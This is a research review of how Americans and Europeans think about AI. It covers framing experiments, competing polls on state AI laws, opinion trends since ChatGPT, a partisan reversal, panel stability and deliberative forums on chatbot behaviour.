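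The researchers analyzed the answers with Bayes factors, which measure how much better the data fit one hypothesis than another. Unlike an ordinary significance test, a Bayes factor can provide evidence that an effect is absent. The 13 outcomes included views on losing control of AI, replacing human workers and AI's overall impact on society. With the two technologies combined, the Bayes factors favored no effect of human-like language on 12 outcomes and were inconclusive on the other.

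A fifth group of 97 people read excerpts about catastrophic risks from AI. They came to see AI's impact on society as much less positive (the data fit a change about 147,000 times better than no change) and had less confidence in safety testing. Their views on who is responsible for harm done by AI users and developers, and on whether AI will replace people at work, barely changed. The questions could therefore detect a change when the content was strong enough. However, the researchers compared this group's answers only before and after reading, without a comparison group, and some people may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

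The result may not extend to trust. In a German experiment with 862 people who read a news-style article about AI, machine-like wording raised trust in the technology. None of this rules out a slow effect from years of daily exposure to human-like language.

### Rival polls on state laws

In 2025 the US Congress considered barring states from regulating AI, and groups on both sides published polls about it. The technology industry association TechNet (2025) found that large majorities supported a single national policy. The Institute for Family Studies, a think tank critical of the ban, found that Americans opposed it by three to one. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that campaigns on children's use of media, published *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban*.

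| Poll | What people judged | Result |
|---|---|---|
| TechNet, June 2025 | One national policy on AI development, set against a "patchwork" of state laws | 76% preferred the national policy |
| TechNet, November 2025 | A single national AI development policy | 75% wanted one |
| Institute for Family Studies, November 2025 | Blocking state AI laws | 57% opposed, 19% in favor |
| Common Sense Media | Stopping states from enacting or enforcing AI and technology laws, given the risk to protections for children online | 70% said Congress should not |

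Several of these questions gave respondents a reason to choose one side. Common Sense Media's mentioned children's safety. In November, TechNet asked voters to agree or disagree that a national standard mattered so that startups could compete, and 69% agreed. In June, TechNet reported that 67% were concerned that a "fragmented patchwork" of state laws would make it harder to beat China. Demand Progress (2025), an advocacy group, said only that the bill would prevent states from passing their own AI laws, and its respondents split 52% to 35%, much more evenly than in the other polls.

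The results are less contradictory than they look. If the two November samples describe the same public, at least 32% of people would both want a single national policy and oppose blocking state laws (75 + 57 − 100). They might want one strong national law and want states free to act until it exists. Blocking state laws without a national replacement would leave people with no AI law at all, and a question about a single national policy doesn't measure support for that.

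These wordings weren't randomly assigned, so the spread in the table doesn't measure the effect of wording. A 2024 poll by America's New Majority Project, a partisan group, has the same limitation. It found that 66% of Americans preferred policies that limit rapid AI development. The group concluded that the threat of China taking the lead could soften that support, which is plausible but would need an experiment to confirm.

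### Articles for and against AI

Experiments that randomly assign frames mostly use one-sided texts. In one from May 2024, about 3,000 Americans read a one-sentence definition of AI. Some then read a mock news article of about 400 words on how AI would benefit health, work, public safety and schools. Others read an equally long article on how it could harm them, and a control group read nothing more. All the questions used seven-point scales.

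The favorable article raised people's expectations of AI's effects by 0.40 points, and the unfavorable one lowered them by 0.80. Support for developing AI further rose by 0.24 after the favorable article and fell by 0.67 after the unfavorable one. The published results give the same two numbers for whether AI's benefits outweigh its risks, so one pair may be a copying error. Support for federal regulation rose by 0.21 after the unfavorable article and didn't change significantly after the favorable one.

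The comparison with the control group is flawed because the researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, but could not remove equally impatient people from the control group, which had no article to read. Both article groups went through the same filter, so the comparison between them is more reliable. They differed by 1.20 points on expectations and 0.91 on support for development.

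Text length seems to matter. An earlier American experiment used single sentences, one hopeful and one warning that AI could end humanity. Support for developing AI was 59% with the hopeful sentence, 55% with the warning and 58% with neither.

Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, found a similar pattern in an experiment on 2,142 Americans. Some participants read that AI could make buildings more efficient and help monitor the environment, and others read about AI's energy use and emissions. Participants rated AI's environmental impact on a scale from −100 to 100, and the control group averaged 8.5. The favorable text raised the rating by 20.5 points, and the unfavorable text lowered it by 29.4. Whether the text came from a scientist or a journalist made almost no difference.

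Support for stricter environmental rules on AI companies moved about a fifth as much. It rose by 5.4 points after the unfavorable text and fell by 4.2 points after the favorable one, though the fall wasn't statistically significant. But support for government subsidies for AI-controlled heating and cooling rose by 15.4 points after the favorable text, which had covered that kind of technology. Policy views can move when a text is directly relevant to the policy.

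Participants in every group that read a text also rated themselves as less informed about AI and the environment than the control group did, by 4 to 5 points out of 100. Perhaps reading a short text made them notice that they had never thought much about the subject. That fits the idea that many of the original answers were nonattitudes, though Brodeur and colleagues did not test it.

Framing can also have very little effect. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), a university summary, describes a March 2024 survey of 2,440 American adults by the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang. They told groups of respondents that AI able to replace workers in many professions would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060, and gave a control group no date. None of the dates meaningfully changed support for retraining programs or a universal basic income, and only the 2060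 date significantly raised people's worry about losing their jobs. It is odd that the most distant date had this effect. Menon and Zhang suggest that it may have seemed more credible, but with several groups and outcomes, the result could also be due to chance.

### Catastrophe against everyday harm

Some researchers and journalists object to talk of AI wiping out humanity because they think it distracts from harms already happening, such as biased decisions and deepfakes. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments with 10,800 participants in total. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June. Each group saw five headlines with opening lines about catastrophic risks, immediate harms or benefits, except for a control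 group that saw none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ between groups in content but not tone.

The catastrophic headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and 0.25 in June. On a ten-point scale in June, the ratings rose by 0.31, but this was not significant after correction for the large number of tests. Ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harm also rose, by 0.18 in February and 0.12 in June, though the June increase was not significant after correction.

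One result pointed toward distraction. In the May experiment, people who had seen the catastrophic headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, just short of significance after correction. In the larger June experiment, they rated it 0.11 points higher. Judging by the p-value, the June data are hard to reconcile with a drop of more than about 0.2 points. Chance doesn't easily explain the gap between the two estimates. The difference could arise because half the May sample was British, or because people rated one statement of each type in May but all of them in June. Overall, the experiments are decent evidence that a few headlines about extinction don't make people care less about present harms.

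The distraction argument is also about governments and funders, and a survey of the public can't test that part of it. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that Hoes and Gilardi's finding counts against distraction of individuals but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

Campaigners have instead studied which messages would get people to act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) showed 1,063 Americans sets of four messages about AI, drawn from a pool of 18, and asked them to pick the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and messages about existential risk came last of the six themes. People aged 18 to 24 ranked existential risk slightly higher, at fourth. The team, from the Seismic Foundation, the agency Blue State and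 the think tank Centre for Future Generations, used the result to argue for campaigns focused on everyday harms.

This method can only rank messages against each other. No one measured opinions before and after, so the ranking can't establish whether any message persuades people. Each theme had only three messages, and one badly received message about an AI therapist lowered the result for the whole mental health theme. The ranking is compatible with Hoes and Gilardi's results, because people can become more convinced that AI could cause a catastrophe and still care more about their jobs.

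### Which answers move

The experiments used different scales, but dividing each change by the length of its scale makes the results roughly comparable. A five-point scale spans 4 points, so a change of 0.25 is about 6% of its length.

| Question | After a favorable text | After an unfavorable text |
|---|---|---|
| AI's effect on the environment (Brodeur and colleagues) | +10% | −15% |
| AI's effect on jobs, health, safety and education (mock articles, May 2024) | +7% | −13% |
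| Support for developing AI further (mock articles) | +4% | −11% |
| AI's capability to cause a catastrophe (Hoes and Gilardi, June 2024) | | +6% |
| Support for federal regulation of AI (mock articles) | No significant change | +3.5% |
| Support for environmental rules on AI companies (Brodeur and colleagues) | −2% (not significant) | +3% |

The standard deviation on scales like these is often around a quarter of the scale's length. If that holds here, the unfavorable texts shifted people's general view of AI by about 0.4 to 0.6 standard deviations and their support for regulation by a little over 0.1. The larger shift is about the usual size for political framing. A 2022 meta-analysis by Eran Amsalem and Alon Zoizner, which pooled 138 experiments, found medium-sized effects on attitudes and emotions (by convention, about half a standard deviation) but negligible effects on behavior. So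 opinion about AI doesn't seem unusually easy to sway, which is slightly surprising for such a new subject.

Bad news generally affected people more than good news did. Brodeur and colleagues cite a review of 47 environmental studies in which self-reported attitudes also responded more to messages about harm.

Framing's effect on people's priorities is harder to judge than its effect on their mood. In Hoes and Gilardi's June experiment, headlines about catastrophic risks changed how capable people thought AI was of causing a catastrophe, but every group still rated immediate harms as more likely.

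Support for regulation may move so little partly because it starts high. Brodeur and colleagues' control group averaged 41.65 on the scale from −100 to 100. Another reason is that the texts were about AI, not regulation. An article on deepfakes has to change what someone thinks of AI before it can change what they think of an AI law, and most of the effect on the first doesn't carry over to the second. The jump in support for subsidies suggests that a text about the law itself, such as one calling it a gift to China, could change support more. YouGov's split test is the closest to such an experiment here, and its differences were small and uncertain. It is therefore too early to say that framing doesn't affect support for regulation.

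### How long a frame lasts, and what happens when someone answers back

All of these framing experiments measured opinion in the same session that people read the text, so they can't show whether a gloomy article still affects readers days later. In a 2011 news-framing experiment on another issue, Sophie Lecheler and Claes de Vreese found effects still present two weeks later. On Zaller and Feldman's account, a frame should fade as other considerations come to mind, but no theory predicts how quickly that would happen for AI.

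How quickly the effect fades matters a lot. Suppose an article lowers support for developing AI by 0.67 points, as the unfavorable mock article did, and the effect halves every week. After four weeks, about 0.04 points would remain. But someone who read a similar article every week would eventually be 1.34 points lower just after each one, twice the effect in the experiment. Measuring the effect of a single exposure could therefore greatly overstate the long-run effect of one article and understate the effect of reading such articles regularly.

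Outside experiments, people also hear opposing messages. Dennis Chong and James Druckman found in 2007 that the quality of competing frames mattered more than how often people heard them, and that competition between frames changed their influence but did not eliminate it. In 2010 they found that opposing messages tended to cancel out when they arrived together. When days or weeks separated the messages, most people gave more weight to the latest one because the effect of the earlier one had faded. But people who thought carefully about the messages as they came in tended to stick with the view they had formed first.

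This means the date of an AI poll can matter as much as its wording. A poll taken just after a prominent warning would mostly reflect the warning, and one taken a month later might reflect the industry's reply. Support for a pause did fall from 69% to 61%, as this would predict, but too many other things changed for the drop to count as evidence. Almost none of the AI experiments presented opposing frames together. YouGov's balanced wording did, and support was 60% with the critics' argument and 61% without it.

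The control groups had also been exposed to framing. By the spring of 2024, Americans had heard more than a year of news about chatbots, job losses and warnings of extinction, and an experiment measures only the added effect of one more text. One possible reason Menon and Zhang's dates didn't change opinion on retraining or basic income is that earlier news had already persuaded those open to persuasion.

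## How have opinions about AI moved over time?

Americans became much more worried about AI between 2022 and 2023, with little net change since. The share whom Pew found more concerned than excited rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in June 2026, but 14 of those 15 points came between two consecutive polls, one in December 2022 and the next in 2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, which is an obvious possible explanation for the jump. Pew also changed its question, but it had made those changes by December 2022, so they can't explain the jump.

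Between those two polls, the share who were more excited than concerned fell from 15% to 10%, and the share who felt both equally fell from 46% to 36%. Most of the newly worried people may have previously felt both equally, though the totals don't show how individuals' views changed.

A careless average can hide even a shift of this size. *Heterogeneous Ordinal Structure Learning with Bayesian Nonparametric Complexity Discovery* (2026), a statistics paper, gives the average answer to Pew's question as 2.272 in 2021 and 2.274 in 2024, which looks like no change at all. Pew lists "more excited" as answer 1, "more concerned" as answer 2 and "equally" as answer 3, and averaging those numbers reproduces the paper's figures:

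- 2021: (0.18 × 1) + (0.37 × 2) + (0.45 × 3) = 2.27
- 2024: (0.11 × 1) + (0.51 × 2) + (0.38 × 3) = 2.27

Someone who goes from excited to concerned raises this average, and someone who goes from the middle to concerned lowers it by the same amount. Concern grew by 14 points, but the average stayed the same because it was calculated as if the three categories were steps on a scale.

### Other trends

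Swiss opinion moved in the same direction at about the same time. Baumann, Urman and colleagues (2025), in *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom*, surveyed 1,514 people in early 2022 and a new sample of 1,488 in the summer of 2023. They asked how acceptable it would be for an AI system to make each of seven decisions, from spotting fake news to releasing a prisoner. Across the seven, the share of answers rejecting AI rose from 47% to 52%. "Not acceptable at all" rose from 23.87% to 30.09%, while "rather unacceptable" fell from 23.38% to 22.03%. Support for leaving such decisions entirely to humans rose from 18% to 26%.

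Baumann and colleagues link the change to the boom in generative AI, and 96% of their second sample had heard of ChatGPT. With only two surveys, 17 months apart, they can't separate the effect of ChatGPT from that of everything else that happened in between. But Pew's jump came in the same period, in a different country and on a different question, which makes their explanation more plausible. In Germany, by contrast, the Weizenbaum Institute found that the share of people who view AI positively rose from 27% in 2023 to 37% in 2025, especially among groups that had been more skeptical.

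The most detailed American series shows a later decline. For *Support for AI Development*, Jones (2026) has surveyed 11 new people on Prolific every day since April 2024, asking how much they agree with the statement "I support further development of artificial intelligence". On a scale from −3 to 3, the average was 0.99 in the first 30 days and 0.46 in the 30 days before June 2026. Eleven answers give almost no information about a single day, so Jones fitted two straight lines to all 766 days. Support rose until 18 April 2025 (give or take five weeks) and then fell by about 1 point a year.

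Jones gives each 30-day average a margin of error of about 0.05, which looks too small. Judging by the spread of answers elsewhere in the paper, a sample of 330 people should have a margin of about 0.18. The drop of 0.53 is still about twice what chance would easily produce. In the May 2024 framing experiment, one unfavorable article lowered support for developing AI by 0.67 points on a scale of the same length. Two years of real news had roughly as large an effect, with a drop of 0.53 from the start of the series and perhaps 0.9 from its peak.

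Pew's totals hardly moved over those two years. People can support less AI development without becoming more worried in their daily lives, so the questions may measure different things. Age probably matters too, because about two thirds of Jones's respondents were under 45, only 5% were 65 or over, and support fell faster among younger people. Pew also reports that young adults' worry has kept climbing. The series therefore probably exaggerates the decline in the country as a whole. Jones predicted an average of 0.01 for December 2026 and a negative average in 2027. That prediction assumes the current trend will continue, but the trend already reversed once in 2025.

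Opinion can also move quickly on one AI question and stay about the same on another. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) at the University of Pennsylvania surveyed about 1,300 Americans in February and March 2026 and again in June and July. The share who expected AI's impact on the country to be negative went from 42% to 39%, well within the margin of error. Opposition to building data centers in the respondent's area went from 49% to 61%. The data center question is only partly about AI, since someone who likes chatbots may still worry about the local water supply. In Jones's series, the odds that people mentioned water or electricity when explaining their answers rose more than sixfold each year.

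### Two parties change places

Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) describes a steady total that concealed a reversal. A team led by Rutgers University surveyed 4,767 American adults in late 2024 and 5,154 in the summer of 2026. In both surveys, 46% expressed confidence in AI to act in the public interest. But confidence fell from 56% to 44% among Democrats and rose from 45% to 56% among Republicans. (Since the two parties averaged about 50% each time, people outside them must have been a good deal less confident.)

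Like Pew's totals, these figures show that each party's average moved, but not how many people changed their answers. Even if the same people were Democrats in both years, anywhere from 12% to 100% of them could have switched. The confident share would still fall from 56% to 44% if every confident Democrat lost confidence and every other Democrat gained it.

The Rutgers figures have extra uncertainty because the team used an online sample with quotas for gender, age, race, ethnicity and region, but not for party. The Democrats it reached in 2026 may have differed somewhat from those it reached earlier, even apart from the effect of people changing parties.

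Even so, the reversal is probably real, because pollsters using other methods found similar movements. Pew, which recruits its panel by random sampling, had found Republicans more concerned than Democrats since 2021, but by 2025 the difference had disappeared. In Jones's series, Republican support for AI development overtook Democratic support in December 2024, a month after Donald Trump won the presidential election. The Washington Times (2026) reported that the two parties viewed AI companies about equally in the 2024 Axios Harris poll, but that by 2026 Democrats had almost no favorable view of them.

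| Question | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in AI to act in the public interest, late 2024 to summer 2026 (Rutgers) | 56% to 44% | 45% to 56% |
| More concerned than excited, 2023 to 2025 (Anderson and Bishop) | 46% to 51% | 59% to 50% |
| Oppose a new data center nearby, early to mid-2026 (Annenberg) | 57% to 69% | 39% to 54% |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI, early to mid-2026 (Annenberg) | 77% to 80% | 53% to 58% |

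The parties moved in opposite directions on general feelings about AI, but in the same direction on the two concrete questions. They also broadly agree about regulation. In the 2026 Rutgers survey, 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans wanted AI strictly regulated because of its potential risks. The party gap on regulation is much larger in the Annenberg survey, at 22 points, probably because people asked whether "the government" has done too little are also judging the Trump administration. A campaigner could accurately cite the Annenberg gap to argue that regulation divides the parties, or the Rutgers gap to argue that it doesn't.

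### Following the same people

Most of Annenberg's respondents took part in both waves (1,241 people). Over four months, their answers about AI's impact on the country correlated at 0.64, and their answers about data centers at 0.55. Their reports of how often they had used AI in the past month correlated at 0.66, so their broad judgement of AI was almost as stable as their reports of recent behavior.

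Heise's method needs three interviews, but two are enough to set a lower limit on reliability. Because true stability can't be higher than 1, the reliability of the question about AI's impact must be at least 0.64, assuming it was equal in both waves. At most 36% of the variation in answers was noise, and if it was that much, nobody really changed their mind. The 0.64 figure is higher than the correlations of 0.3 to 0.5 in Converse's panel, although his interviews were two years apart. It also leaves out the roughly one in eight panelists for whom Annenberg had no usable pair of answers. Most of them presumably answered "not sure" at least once, and they are the people most likely to have nonattitudes.

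A correlation of 0.64 means that many people could change their answers even if the total stayed flat. Suppose that 40% of people expect a negative impact in each wave, and that the correlation between their yes-or-no answers is also 0.64. The share who say "negative" both times is then 0.4² + (0.64 × 0.4 × 0.6), or about 31%. About 9% of the public would stop saying "negative" and another 9% would start, so more than one person in six would have switched in four months. Some of that switching would be noise, but either way a politician would find it hard to rely on a particular voter's support.

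A much smaller panel covers a longer period. Suh, Hadley and Saha (2026), in *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*, re-surveyed 114 of the 149 Americans who had completed an experiment on using AI for social and emotional support. Between August 2024 and August 2025, their average score for positive attitudes toward AI fell from 3.90 to 3.65 on a five-point scale, though 30% of participants became more positive. The average for negative attitudes fell from 3.54 to 3.17. Suh and colleagues conclude that both positive and negative feelings about AI had weakened.

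The fall in negative attitudes may actually be a rise. The standard scoring of this questionnaire reverses the negative questions, so that a higher score always means a more favorable view, and Suh and colleagues don't state which direction they used. The positive and negative scores both rose during the 2024 experiment, fell the following year, and were slightly higher among people assigned to use AI. Scores that both measure favorability would naturally move together like this. If the study used the standard scoring, the panel became more hostile to AI on both measures, in line with Jones's series.

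Their paper gives correlations between waves for people's motivation to use AI (0.73 over fourteen months and 0.75 over twelve) but doesn't give them for attitudes. These correlations are probably higher than those for Annenberg's questions partly because the motivation measure averages twelve questions, which cancels out some of the noise. The panel is also unusual, since everyone in it had volunteered for a five-week study of AI, and those who came back a year later were older and less impulsive than those who didn't.

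The Leibniz-Institut für Wissensmedien (IWM) in Tübingen, Germany, has the most promising data. Its researchers surveyed Americans six times between September 2024 and July 2025 about their trust in AI, attitudes and perceived risks. Henestrosa (2025), in *Data Descriptor for HMC Data Set*, reports that participation fell from 1,007 people to 514, while the share who used AI rose from 76% to 89%. Some of that rise may come from non-users dropping out. The descriptor gives no correlations between waves, and IWM's *Longitudinal Dataset of Psychological Variables Influencing AI Perception and Usage* listed several analyses as in progress in January 2026. The data are public, so anyone could apply Heise's method to three of the six waves. Because the sample consists mainly of AI users, the results would provide little information about people who have never thought about the subject.

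Larger panels exist, but researchers have used them for other questions, such as what predicts attitudes toward AI. In *Political Trust and Attitudes Toward AI*, Koivula, Oksanen and colleagues (2026) surveyed 8,806 people in six European countries in three waves and found that people who generally trust political institutions, especially the European Union, have more favorable attitudes toward AI. Their summary doesn't report how stable those attitudes were. So there is very little evidence on whether individuals keep their opinions about AI. None of these publications reports the three correlations needed to estimate the reliability of even one attitude question about AI.

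### Do people follow their party?

The timing of the party reversal suggests that some people take their view of AI from party cues, which are politicians' signals of where their party stands. Jones suggests that people support a powerful new technology more when their own party controls the government, but also mentions AI's growing association with Elon Musk and its commercialization. All three would produce roughly the same trend, so it is hard to tell from the trend alone which of them caused the reversal.

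Politicians' positions were also changing. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026), in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, surveyed 129 state legislators and studied debates over AI laws in three states. They found that lawmakers from both parties cooperated easily at first, but that cooperation became harder as AI became tied to issues that one party already regarded as its own, and as proposals moved from soft measures to stricter ones. Voters therefore had more cues to follow than a few years earlier.

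Surveys show that opinions on AI line up with party, but they can't show which came first. In *Causal Beliefs and the Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, Borwein, Magistro and colleagues (2026) analyzed a survey of 6,056 Americans and Canadians. Using latent class analysis, which groups people with similar patterns of answers, they found four sets of beliefs about who wins and loses from AI. People who saw AI as a threat to workers and consumers preferred policies that delay job losses over ones that help workers adapt. These beliefs already followed party lines, and the team concluded that politicians could easily exploit the divisions.

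Some voters may have copied their party's view, while others may have picked a party that suited views they already held about workers and business. Dolan (2026), in *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence*, a news article about the study, suggests that voters tend to adopt the views of their chosen leaders, but a single survey can't establish that. *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) leaves the same question open. Its German and American data show that supporters of the Green Party and the Democratic Party are more in favor of moderating AI's output, but they might have wanted that before their parties took a position. The North American survey also took place before the parties changed places, since YouGov carried it out in November 2023, according to a project note from Caltech.

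An experiment can establish the direction of causation. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) ran the largest one on AI so far for *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, recruiting 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and November 2024. Some read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement about AI and automation by a fictitious politician with no party affiliation, and a control group read nothing. In the control group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised this share by 6.7 points and the balanced one by 4.0, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6.

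The statements mostly moved people away from their earlier beliefs. The optimistic one reduced demand for intervention among pessimists, and the pessimistic one raised fears about jobs mainly among optimists. Battiston and colleagues also let everyone choose among three petitions. The optimistic and balanced statements made people 3 to 3.5 points less likely to want to sign any, and shifted those who did want to sign toward the balanced petition. The team concluded that politicizing AI reduces polarization, and that this may explain why parties had said so little about AI.

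That conclusion seems too strong for the United States after 2024. Readers couldn't tell whether the politician was on their side, so they had little to react to except the argument. With a familiar name attached, the same text might have pushed the two parties apart. When the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked whether Kamala Harris would have handled AI regulation better than Donald Trump, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans said yes. This 65-point gap was the smallest of any issue in the survey, but it was still far larger than the gap on regulation itself. (Much of it must reflect what people think of Harris and Trump.)

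Battiston and colleagues also questioned 2,991 of their participants again about two months later, which the single-session framing experiments didn't do. They found no remaining difference between the groups in demand for intervention or in support for any specific policy. With roughly 750 people per group, the margin of error on such a difference is about 5 points. The 6.7-point effect of the pessimistic statement had therefore probably shrunk, but 2 or 3 points of it could have remained undetected.

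To test the effect of party cues directly, researchers would need to randomly attribute the same AI proposal to a Republican leader, a Democratic leader or no one, then survey the participants again weeks later. Jones's idea about power is easier to test because an ordinary repeated poll would be enough. If the idea is right, Republicans and Democrats should switch places again once a Democrat becomes president.

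## What happens to opinions after information, argument and discussion?

Most people answer poll questions about AI within seconds. If they are improvising, their answers should change or become firmer after they learn about the subject and hear both sides. People with settled views should mostly keep them, because they have heard the arguments before. The Stanford political scientist James Fishkin built the deliberative poll on this idea in the 1980s. Organisers survey a random sample, hand out balanced briefing material, let people discuss it in small groups and question experts, and then repeat the survey. *Justification of principles for healthcare priority setting* lists three faults in ordinary polls that Fishkin wanted to fix: people may lack the facts, not see how their judgements bear on one another, or have no motive to think about the matter.

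Opinions formed this way should also last longer. *Mammography screening*, a paper on a Danish deliberative poll, argues that the more arguments people have already met, the less likely they are to meet a new one that changes their minds. This isn't guaranteed, since Zaller and Feldman's respondents who stopped to think gave no steadier answers. But those respondents could draw only on what they already knew, while a briefing adds information.

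### The 2025 consultation survey

The Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* compressed part of this process into a 20-minute online questionnaire. The program, based at the University of Maryland, surveyed 1,202 American adults in the summer of 2025. There was no discussion, but respondents did get a briefing and a debate. For the main proposal they went through four steps:

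1. They read what AI programs do, what benefits people expect and what has gone wrong. The text then contrasted two approaches to regulation: acting after a product has done harm, or testing it first, as the government does with new drugs.
2. They read the proposal. New AI programs that make important decisions, such as who gets a loan or a job, would have to pass tests for lawfulness, security and bias before general use.
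3. They rated how convincing they found five arguments for the proposal and five against, in alternation.
4. They read the proposal again, rated it from 0 (not at all acceptable) through 5 ("just tolerable") to 10, and finally chose to favor or oppose it.

Between 77% and 84% of respondents found each argument in favor convincing. The most convincing was about software that had wrongly accused thousands of people of unemployment fraud. Majorities of 59% to 69% also found the arguments against convincing, most often the one that officials could slip their own political bias into the tests. At least 45% of respondents must have found both that argument and the one about biased AI convincing. This closely resembles Zaller and Feldman's account of people who hold considerations on both sides, although some respondents may simply call most arguments convincing.

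Respondents then judged five more proposals, four of them after a shorter debate and one, on audits, with no arguments of its own.

| Proposal | All | Republicans | Democrats | Independents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test AI that makes important decisions before use | 79% | 84% | 81% | 63% |
| Let the government audit such AI once in use | 78% | 82% | 78% | 65% |
| Make companies disclose training data on request | 74% | 77% | 76% | 61% |
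| Label deepfakes | 80% | 83% | 81% | 65% |
| Ban deepfakes in campaign advertisements | 80% | 83% | 78% | 75% |
| Work for a treaty banning weapons that fire without a human decision | 74% | 75% | 77% | 63% |

Republicans and Democrats were never more than 5 points apart. They differed more from independents, 46% of whom had heard little or nothing about recent developments in AI, compared with 31% of the whole sample.

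Although 79% favored testing, only 70% rated the proposal above "just tolerable", so at least 9% of the sample favored it but rated it "just tolerable" or lower.

The survey can't show whether the briefing or the arguments changed anyone's mind, because respondents weren't asked about the proposals beforehand and there was no control group. Comparing the results with ordinary polls gives a rough idea. The Leadership Conference, a civil rights coalition that campaigns for such rules, found that 75% of adults wanted companies using AI for decisions about jobs, loans and housing to prove that it doesn't discriminate. That is close to the survey's 79%, which suggests that the ten arguments made little difference to overall support.

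Polls with broader questions have lower figures. In early 2026 the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 65% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, and Public Citizen, an advocacy group, cites an April 2025 poll in which 64% of registered voters wanted the government to regulate it. The answer format could explain the gap, because almost nobody in the Maryland survey is recorded as undecided. A poll with 65% in favor, 17% against and 18% unsure would also come out at 79% if the unsure people split in the same proportions as everyone else.

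### Before and after a weekend of discussion

*Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) describes a deliberative poll that Meta held with Stanford in October 2023 on how chatbots should behave. Over a weekend, 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States alternated between small online groups and sessions with experts. They answered surveys before and after the weekend to measure how their opinions changed. Another 1,108 people who had also expressed interest in taking part answered both surveys without attending.

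Among the American participants, average ratings of 16 of the 36 proposals shifted significantly between the two surveys, but only 4 shifts were significant after subtracting the change in the control group. After the same subtraction, 7 shifts were significant in Brazil, 8 in Germany and 11 in Spain. Chance alone would produce about 2 per country. Subtracting also adds noise, which probably hid some real effects. The small number of shifts in the averages might mean that most people already had views that survived discussion, or that discussion pushed different people in opposite directions.

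The largest American shift was against letting chatbots use past conversations without telling the user. Participants' average rating fell from 5.11 to 4.15 on a scale from 0 to 10, and opposition rose from 36% to 52%. But the control group's rating also fell by 0.37 points, so only about 0.6 points of the drop can be attributed to the event. In Germany, the largest effect was on support for relying on sources from the user's own country, which rose by 1.0 point relative to people who had not taken part. Participants' ratings rose by 0.48 points, and the rest of the effect came from a fall in non-participants' ratings.

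The evidence that people firmed up their views was clearer. The share of the German participants who answered "don't know" when asked whether chatbots meant for amusement should favor edgy, unpredictable responses fell from 19% before the event to 5% afterwards. This is consistent with people forming opinions where they had none, though some may have felt obliged to give an opinion after spending a weekend on the subject.

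Discussion moved opinion much further in Norway. *Knowledge and support for AI in the public sector* (Arnesen, Broderstad and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2022 deliberative poll on three government uses of AI. The 118 participants read about the uses, discussed them and questioned experts, while 89 controls only answered the surveys. The study's supplement, *Knowledge and Support for Artificial Intelligence in the Public Sector* (2024), gives average support on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 is neutral.

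| Use of AI | Participants | Controls | Difference in change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding where refugees settle | 4.28 to 5.22 | 4.19 to 4.26 | +0.88 |
| Deciding who gets parole | 3.58 to 4.49 | 3.49 to 3.42 | +0.97 |
| Choosing which people on sick leave to invite to a meeting about returning to work | 4.32 to 5.17 | 4.00 to 4.06 | +0.80 |

The margin of error on each difference is roughly half a point or slightly more, so the gains are real but their exact size is uncertain. They amount to 13% to 16% of the scale's length, as much as the strongest one-sided texts produced in the framing experiments. On parole, the average participant went from leaning against to leaning in favor within a day, so polls taken that morning and that evening would have supported opposite conclusions.

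The topic may partly explain the contrast with Meta's forum. A Norwegian who had never thought about how the state distributes refugees could learn a lot in a day, whereas more than half of Meta's participants in every country had already used a chatbot.

Participants in later forums have mostly supported AI with conditions. At Meta's third forum, in October 2024, about 900 people in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey discussed AI agents, which carry out tasks for their users. According to Stanford CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*, most valued transparency and consent and were uncomfortable with agents acting in ways they couldn't see. In Serban's *Deliberating AI in India*, the largest gain in approval, 17.9%, was for letting users choose and update what an agent remembers.

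In November 2025, Stanford and six companies, including Meta and Microsoft, held another forum with 503 people from the United States and India. Stanford CDDRL's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants favored AI agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of using them for medical and financial ones, but were more open to those uses if users had to approve the final step. Neither that account nor Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* reports how far opinions moved or mentions a control group.

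### Learning or influence?

Supporters of deliberation interpret these changes as learning. Tech Policy Press concludes from the forums that people are open to many chatbot uses if they are "properly informed". *DeliberationBench* (2026), a test of how chatbots affect their users' views, uses opinion change in deliberative polls as a standard for good influence. It cites earlier research in which participants gained knowledge and became less polarized on complex policy questions.

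The Norwegian results fit this account, since participants' rating of their own knowledge of AI rose by about 0.4 points on a five-point scale and the controls' didn't change. So does one result from Meta's forum. The share of American participants who agreed that chatbots replicate biases in their training data rose from 57% to 69%, while the share who thought AI had a positive impact rose from 50% to 54%. People seem to have absorbed an unflattering fact and still warmed to the technology. (Both figures are simple before-and-after comparisons, without the controls.)

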